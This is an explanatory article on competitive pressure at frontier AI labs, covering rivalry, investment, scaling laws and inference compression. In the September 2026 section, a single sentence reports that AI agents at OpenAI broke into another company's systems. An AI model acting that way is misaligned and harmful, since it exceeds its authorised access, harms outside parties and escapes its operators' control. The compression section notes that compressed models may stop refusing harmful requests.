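# Accelerationist Pressure in AI Development and the Arguments for Restraint

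## What is accelerationist pressure in AI development?

Accelerationist pressure consists of the incentives that favor faster and larger AI development over caution. These incentives come from markets, investors, governments and people's convictions. The pressure is strongest on frontier labs, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are slightly behind.

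A lab can be under accelerationist pressure without accepting accelerationism, the view that people ought to speed up AI development. Many of the people who run and staff the labs say this is their situation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. It says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described a similar bind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that building too fast is "reckless", but that not building at all deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

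The remedy depends on whether labs move fast because their leaders believe in speed or mainly because of incentives. Changing the leaders' minds would be enough if belief were the cause, but under strong incentives a chief executive who came to favor caution would still have to compete with other labs, answer to shareholders and meet payroll.

AI companies' claims that competitors forced them to act as they did deserve some suspicion, because the excuse is convenient. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the labs had stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race they now complain about. He also thinks that all of them "succumb to the incentives". These claims are compatible, because the labs can be under real pressure that they partly created.

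### From training run to paying customer

A frontier model starts as a very large set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, engineers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and keep adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and labs bill customers by the token. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token; lower is better.

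The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a proof, fixing software or completing a long task on a computer. A grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters towards whatever scored well. Labs have come to rely on this stage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, and the change roughly coincided with labs' greater focus on reinforcement learning. Much of the work on alignment, making a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend, also happens during this stage.

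Before release, the lab's staff and sometimes outsiders test the model for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour. They may also check its monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what the model is doing and why. If the results are bad, the lab is supposed to follow its frontier safety policy. This is its published set of rules on which safeguards it needs at each level of capability. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to the lab, could examine the earlier stages too. After release, customers pay for inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

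Restraint here means deliberately choosing to train, release or use less AI than one could, or to do so later. A lab can take more time to be careful at any of these steps. Business Standard lists the main forms: delaying a large training run, holding back a release, limiting access to dangerous capabilities, tightening security, or asking for more outside evaluation before continuing.

Some forms of restraint cost more than others. If a lab postpones a training run, expensive chips stand idle or go to other work. If it lengthens testing, a finished product earns nothing while rivals sell theirs. Limiting access costs less. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general customers. Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is for organisations that pass a verification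 programme and for some enterprise security customers.

Capping the effort a model uses at inference would also cap its capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. At the lowest setting, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku 5.5, did at full effort (36). However, paying customers would notice a cap on effort the same day.

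### Scale, cheap inference and volume

The pressure rewards some kinds of progress, such as scale, more than others. Parameter scaling means improving models by giving them more parameters, with the data and computation to match, and it requires enormous numbers of chips. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

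Another priority is cheaper inference, which a lab can achieve by storing each parameter in fewer bits, training a smaller model, or getting the model to reason in fewer steps before it answers. "Inference compression" covers all the methods that make each answer cheaper or faster. The third priority is "output maximization", which means measuring success by the volume of tokens, code, releases, users or revenue. Both phrases are descriptive labels, not standard terms. Engineers would speak of quantization (fewer bits), distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) or token efficiency, and they have no settled name for pursuing volume.

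The falling cost of inference is the fastest-moving source of accelerationist pressure. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026, matched its September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Over the longer run, Epoch's researchers found that the price of a given level of performance has dropped faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Stewart (2026) summarised this result in *The Epoch Brief*, along with another on OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding.

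The priorities reinforce one another. Cheaper answers increase use, which brings in revenue to pay for the next round of chips. The priorities also compete, because a chip that is serving customers today can't be training next year's model.

### Where the pressure comes from

Competition is the first source of pressure, because the leading models are so close that their order depends on the benchmark. On 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable's score as 65, but Fable leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with Astra at 62, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two are also level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Evaluating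 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra ahead on GDPx, a benchmark the research firm SemiAnalysis built around high-value fields such as chip design and finance.

A lab's lead tends to be short. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times and lasted a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A lab that spends two more months testing a finished model therefore delays its release by longer than the median lead. Google's year shows how quickly a lab's position can change. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis's Max Kan wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", a verdict that Birchtree's *How cooked is Gemini?* (2026) quoted but called overdramatic. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had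 tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index.

Other developers trail the leaders by larger but still short gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. These measurements are imprecise. When Artificial Analysis changed its mix of tests in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Among the other American labs, Meta's recent Muse Ember competes mainly on price, and xAI had Grok 4.8 in limited testing in November, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

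First place on an index may be worth less than the attention it gets. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two index leaders, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. But a lab can fear falling in the ranking even if it doesn't believe in the index. In its revised safety policy of early 2026, Anthropic explicitly ties its caution to its position against rivals, promising to delay dangerous development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

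Investors are a second source of pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now releases the Grok models, launched new systems amid intense competition (Hess, 2026, *Release of GPT-Live and Grok 4.5 shows boundaries*), and both companies moved towards stock-market listings soon after. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presented the launch as just what Anthropic wanted before its own expected listing. This is a journalist's reading of the timing, not evidence that the listing set the date. In a January essay, Amodei had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", Quartz reported. In one clear case on the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not go public in 2026 because safety made it "an ill-advised moment" and that "we don't feel pressure on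 that", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026).

A lab that refuses a job may lose the customer and see a competitor do the work anyway. Early in 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Caution does not always drive customers away, however. Consumers reacted the other way, and Axios found Anthropic's app at the top of Apple's download charts within days.

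Competition for staff is the source of accelerationist pressure with the least evidence. Business Standard lists researchers, along with customers and capital, among the things labs compete for, and the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) also includes talent in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. The usual reasoning is that good researchers want to work where the best models are. Yet staff also push for caution. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the speed of development.

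Governments add pressure by treating AI as a contest between nations. The US government regards staying ahead of China in AI as a strategic matter, so an American lab that proposes to slow down faces accusations of helping China.

The last source of pressure is the belief that whoever arrives first wins. It rests mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help more. If that loop became strong enough, a lead of a few weeks could grow, and second place might be worth very little. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the labs of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei wrote that the process "is starting to happen across the industry", while OpenAI says that a fully autonomous version is not happening today. Nobody has shown that a small lead would compound, and the record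 so far, with a new leader every couple of months, suggests that it would not. Still, a lab that gives the belief even a modest probability has a reason to hurry that is separate from price cuts and stock-market timing.

### September 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He proposed to achieve this through outside evaluators, common standards and international coordination. Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let in embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) had reported both endorsements by that afternoon. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call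 to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work.

Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new models that were more powerful and cheaper. The subheading of Campbell's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (2026) read, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." Anthropic followed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. That same day, OpenAI began to roll out a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT, and on 8 October Google Cloud announced a workplace agent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Between 7 October and 18 November, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to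 Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

This was not necessarily hypocrisy. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time over safeguards and letting outsiders confirm them. Several of the autumn's products were cheaper versions of existing capabilities. Outside evaluators, including METR and the AI Security Institute, tested Fable 5.2 before its release. Labs had also paused some training over the summer, after agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

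Still, the frontier did not visibly slow. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index, a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Most of the training for a model released in November may have been decided before the essay, so this is weak evidence about whether the chief executives meant what they said. It fits the coordination problem that Business Standard describes, in which slowing down looks sensible if every major developer does it but damaging to any developer that suspects a rival of carrying on. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. Eight days later OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale at exactly the same price, also a cut of a fifth.

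## Why do frontier labs keep building larger models?

Frontier labs keep building larger models because more computation has improved models at a rate that engineers can forecast. "Larger" no longer means mainly more parameters. The forecasts began with pretraining, though, and they are still the clearest explanation of why a company would commit billions of dollars to a model that doesn't exist yet.

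### The arithmetic of scaling

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. Error is usually measured by the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

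The best-known formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, but never reach zero.

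Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but these were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early, as team members later confirmed. The team had also rounded β down from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants imply that a lab should use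 about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20. DeepMind's two other methods had also pointed to about 20, the ratio the team used for its own large model, Chinchilla.

With the corrected constants, a tenfold increase in parameters divides the parameter term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2. For a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), that term falls from 0.081 to 0.037. The other two terms don't change, so ten times the computation reduces the total loss by only 0.045, or about 2%. Using the same computation to increase both parameters and data reduces the loss slightly more.

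| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.974 | 7.20 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.929 | 6.88 |
| Ten times the computation, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10 | 1.921 | 6.83 |
| Ten times the parameters and the data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.886 | 6.59 |

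The larger runs in the table lie far outside the range of the fitted models, and the constants are uncertain (the standard error on B is more than half its value), so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Each tenfold increase in computation, if the lab splits it well, removes about a third of the remaining distance to E, so each gain is smaller than the last.

The scaling formula predicts diminishing returns, and a lab that believes in scaling has already accepted them. It is betting that small drops in loss will produce skills people will pay for. Chinchilla offers some support for this. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against 7.75 for DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, and any test material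 in that text may have inflated its scores, but Hoffmann and colleagues thought this less of a concern for MMLU.

Skills don't always rise steeply with spending on computing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in an older study that increasing a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%. But the record pass rates were already higher than that, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

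### From more parameters to more data

Early research on scaling favored adding parameters over adding data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, found that loss fell predictably as models grew. For a compute budget ten times larger, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Labs followed this advice closely. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

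Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Engineers lower it on a schedule during a training run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, which skewed the advice towards larger models. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small.

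In the corrected formula, Gopher's parameter term is about 0.05 and its data term is about 0.13, so most of its avoidable error came from training on too little text. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation with a quarter of the parameters, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. That is only one comparison at large scale, but a smaller one had a similar result. With the same amount of computation, a model with 2.8 billion parameters outperformed one with 4.74 billion, the size based on Kaplan's advice.

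An insight like this can substitute for chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's as a multiplier on compute. By the corrected formula, a balanced run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. The balance is also easy to keep. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same at every compute budget.

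Chinchilla slowed the growth in parameters but gave labs no reason to spend less. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a one-trillion-parameter model would be the best use of a computing budget only if that budget were about 220 times what was used to train Gopher, and that the model would need 21 trillion tokens of text. A lab could read that estimate as a warning against huge models or as a list of the resources it needed to acquire to build one.

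### What labs try to maximize now

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after release. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model half the size needs roughly half the compute. A lab that expects heavy use can therefore use less compute overall by training a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests. Engineers call this overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models kept learning during extremely long training runs, but more slowly than the scaling laws had predicted.

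Reinforcement learning gave labs another way to use computation. They can also use more at inference, by letting a model reason for longer or try several answers. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, shows the effect of computation at inference. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 approaches and attributed the later jump to computation used while solving the puzzles rather than to massive pretraining. One model with only 7 million parameters reached 45% by repeatedly refining its answers.

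Labs now mainly try to maximize capability for the total cost of a model, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, rather than parameter count alone. Adding parameters is one way to increase capability, but often not the cheapest.

This doesn't mean that labs have stopped scaling. They have more things to scale, and most of them run on the same chips.

### Mixture-of-experts models

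Mixture-of-experts models also make headline parameter counts misleading. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into groups of parameters called "experts". For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts, and the model doesn't use the rest.

Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, is a recent example. The company previewed it on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), citing the technical documentation, reported that it had 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the active number as 52 billion for the general release in November. Computation per token depends on the active parameters, so the model needs about 20 times less computation per token than a dense model of the same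 total size.

The saving doesn't extend to memory. The router may select any expert at any moment, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that even with each parameter compressed to four bits, the model takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre GPUs. The design suits companies that serve many customers from large machines much better than it suits someone with a laptop.

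A mixture-of-experts design also lets total size grow faster than running costs. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reported that the previous model, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Within a year, total parameters rose by 56% and active parameters by 27%. Google's GLaM, also a mixture of experts, already had 1.2 trillion parameters in 2021.

Large 4 also shows how much a model can change after pretraining. Between the October preview and the release of the weights, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. Lautier notes that it still ranked only fifth among open-weight models on the general Artificial Analysis index. That is lower than its parameter count alone would suggest.

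### How predictable returns create pressure

Most research is hard to budget for because nobody knows whether the next experiment will work. Scaling laws made part of AI research easier to budget for. A lab can train a few hundred small models, fit a curve and estimate the loss of a model that costs thousands of times more, before seeking the money to train it. This matters because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observed, a lab can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

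According to Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), models get predictably more capable with investment, "even without targeted innovation", which makes building larger ones commercially attractive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attributes this decade's surge in AI capital investment largely to faith in scaling laws. That is a judgement about investors' motives rather than a measurement, and revenue growth and fear of rivals would also draw in money.

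After first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this will go to things other than AI, and much of the AI spending will go toward serving customers rather than training new models. Epoch AI's September ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Mistral, by comparison, trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips.

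Companies have to order chips, buildings and power connections long before they use them, often by years. By the time a model is ready to train, most of the cost is already sunk, and the chips lose value whether or not they are running. If everything covered by the $725 billion lasted five years, the four companies would lose about $2.8 billion of value a week. A safety team that asks for a month's delay does so while these losses accumulate, even if its own project accounts for a small part of the total.

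The cost of pausing a training run depends on what else the lab can do with its chips. If customers want more inference than the lab can supply, it can move the chips to serving them and lose little at first. If demand is weak, or the lab raised its money on the promise of a new model, the pause is much more expensive. Restraint is therefore still possible after heavy investment, but the investment favors forms of restraint that keep the chips in use.

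Labs can also use scaling curves to predict their rivals' progress. A lab that hears of a competitor's new data centre can estimate roughly how far the competitor's model's loss will fall and when, without assuming that the competitor has had a brilliant idea. This makes the timing of falling behind seem predictable, which is a stronger reason to order hardware now than a vague fear of being overtaken.

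Scaling laws forecast a model's loss but not its specific abilities, which is a problem for safety. Bowman's second point was that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product of investment. A lab may know in advance that its next model will have a perplexity of 6.8 without knowing whether it will be able to break into a computer network. This makes the financial return easier to plan for than the safeguards. A limit on development based on perplexity could also fail to exclude models with dangerous abilities.

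### The case against "bigger is better"

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, make the fullest case that the field has put too much emphasis on scale. They accept that scale is useful, but dispute that it is what drives better performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also argue that the focus on scale distorts research and concentrates power.

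In plots of scores against model size for six kinds of task, including medical imaging, object detection and language, the scores level off in all six. In other results, language models of similar size differ in performance as much as models of different sizes do. For the tables of data that businesses typically keep, older methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. In one study of seizures after epilepsy treatment, simple logistic regression did as well as deep learning. A robot that could serve dishes relied on a vision network with only 11 million parameters.

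The gains of 2025 and 2026 support the claim that scale alone isn't enough, at least when scale means parameter count. Three weeks of extra training improved Large 4 more than many increases in size would have, and the 7-million-parameter puzzle solver beat far larger models from a few years earlier. The Chinchilla results also supported this claim in 2022.

The claim about levelling off has held up less well. Scores on any test have to level off as they approach 100%, but harder tests keep leaving room for improvement. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) questioned whether ever-bigger language models would reach human-like general intelligence, but the best score on the Epoch index has kept climbing since. The third version of ARC-AGI asks a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. When the full version came out in March 2026, the best frontier model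 scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This gain is evidence against a general levelling off, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it came from a larger model and how much from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, since the leading closed labs don't normally publish parameter counts.

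Whether scale is necessary depends on the task. A small model often suffices for a well-defined job such as finding organs in a scan, and Varoquaux and colleagues seem clearly right about such jobs. On hard, general problems, small models lag far behind. Vahdati and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the best entry in a contest with strict hardware limits scored 24% on the second version of ARC-AGI. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, at $13.62 per puzzle. Frontier labs sell one model for thousands of different jobs, so the success of small specialised models gives them little reason to change course. Vahdati and colleagues add that larger models' higher scores may partly reflect test material in the training data, a problem Varoquaux and colleagues also raise about benchmarks in general.

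The argument about research and power doesn't depend on any of these scores. Varoquaux and colleagues describe a cycle in which beating benchmarks wins publication, jobs and funding, and scale is the surest way to beat them. Reviewers then ask for large-scale experiments that most university labs can't afford, so the labs come to depend on companies for computing power. Questions that need little computation, such as how to tell when a model is unsure or why it gave a particular answer, get less attention. Varoquaux and colleagues support the parts of this cycle with examples but don't measure how research would differ without it. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* also found investment highly concentrated in a few model companies, in a year when AI start-ups were on course to raise nearly $200 billion.

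*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from the critique that scaling should not be the default, but should not be discouraged everywhere either. It proposes that researchers compare each large model with a simpler one, report the computation and energy used, and stop asking one another for ever more expensive experiments. These norms apply to publishing, so a frontier lab that publishes little could ignore them.

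In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) raises a related objection from safety engineering, arguing that "blind belief in scaling" itself contributes to hazards. He sees safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and their organisation, so nobody can build it into a model alone. If he is right, a hospital or bank can learn very little from a model's lower loss about whether it can use the model safely, even if the lab forecast that loss accurately.

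The shift away from parameter counts makes small models more useful than they were in 2022, which weakens one part of the critique of bigger-is-better thinking. But it strengthens another part, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use computation, and the companies with the largest data centres can do the most of both.

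## Why do labs compress inference, and what can it cost in safety?

Labs compress inference because every token a model writes takes computation, memory and time. Reducing these lets a lab serve more customers on the same chips, cut its prices, or have the model reason for longer at the same price. But some compression methods alter the model, and engineers who check that the compressed copy is still capable don't always check that it still refuses what the original refused.

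### What a token costs

Memory is often the tightest limit. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and about 0.53 terabytes at 4 bits. The real saving is slightly smaller because the operator also has to store the numbers that decode the compressed parameters. This is partly why the four-bit version needs about 0.61 terabytes.

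Fewer bits also make a model faster. Before a chip can compute the next token, it has to read every active parameter from memory. Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters per token, which means reading 104 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 26 at 4 bits. On memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of a recent data-centre chip, the reading alone takes 13 milliseconds at 16 bits and about 3 at 4 bits. Operators reduce the reading time per customer by answering many customers at once, since one read can serve several of them. They also have to keep each customer's conversation in memory, so parameters that take up less space leave room for more customers.

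### How the methods work

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it. A common version uses four bits, which can distinguish 16 values. Software splits the parameters into groups of 64 and marks out 16 evenly spaced levels from the lowest value in each group to the highest. It then replaces each parameter with the number of the nearest level. If a group runs from −0.12 to 0.18, the levels are 0.02 apart, and a parameter of 0.053 is rounded to 0.06. Storing the step size and starting point for each group adds about half a bit per parameter. More careful methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text through the model and use the results to choose the rounded values.

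Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher gives a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combine both lessons in one formula for the error that training reduces:

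L = (1 − α)L_CE + αL_KD

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the text. L_KD measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The weight α, here 0.5, sets the balance between them. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. DeepSeek did this when it trained existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, its large reasoning model.

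Training a smaller model to perform as well as a larger one usually takes more computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that distillation and overtraining together cut inference computation tenfold for every ten- to hundredfold increase in training computation. A tenfold cut therefore reduces total computation only if the model's lifetime inference would otherwise use at least 10 times, and perhaps 110 times, as much computation as the original training run. Smaller cuts reduce the total at much lower levels of use.

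Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least. Engineers score each parameter, for example by its size or its effect on the loss, delete those with the lowest scores, and briefly retrain the model to recover some of the lost performance. Deleting scattered parameters saves little time on ordinary chips, which process parameters in blocks. Removing whole layers saves more time but tends to damage the model more.

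Speculative decoding speeds up a large model without changing it. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one token because it reads the parameters only once. The software accepts a proposed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's, and after a rejection it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone. If each proposed token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the draft model proposes four at a time, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. This method shouldn't affect safety behaviour unless the operator loosens the rule to accept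 tokens that would narrowly fail it.

A lab can also train a model to reason in fewer tokens. During reinforcement learning, the grader subtracts a small penalty for length from the score for a correct answer. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a correct answer that took 2,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one that took 12,000 scores 0.4. Training therefore favours the shorter answer, but if the penalty is too high, the model learns to guess.

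### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Labs have cut the cost of a token while using more tokens on each task. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance, such as last year's best score, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running the best models of the time on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models became larger and reasoned for longer.

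Better methods explain only part of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold annual fall to algorithms, after limiting their analysis to open models to reduce the effects of competition on prices and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It also cites raw prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score required, so the largest figures apply to particular tests rather than to AI in general.

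A customer's bill depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $40 per million output tokens for their leading models, so an answer that takes 2,000 tokens costs 8 cents and one that takes 50,000 costs $2. November's 20% price cut saves a customer nothing if the model uses 25% more tokens per task. Competition encourages labs to use more tokens, because longer reasoning raises the scores they compete on and cheaper tokens make it affordable. Labs can therefore spend much of what they save through compression on more computation.

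### When capability depends on inference

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if labs get new capability mainly from inference instead of pretraining. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four tenfold increases, so it is equivalent to about 2.8 tenfold increases in pretraining (4 × 0.7).

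Frontier AI has resembled software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer. Such a business rewards low prices and fast growth, and it tends to leave only a few large companies. If most of the cost shifts from development to producing answers, each new customer adds substantial costs, and smaller companies may have more room to compete. Customers who pay more also get better answers.

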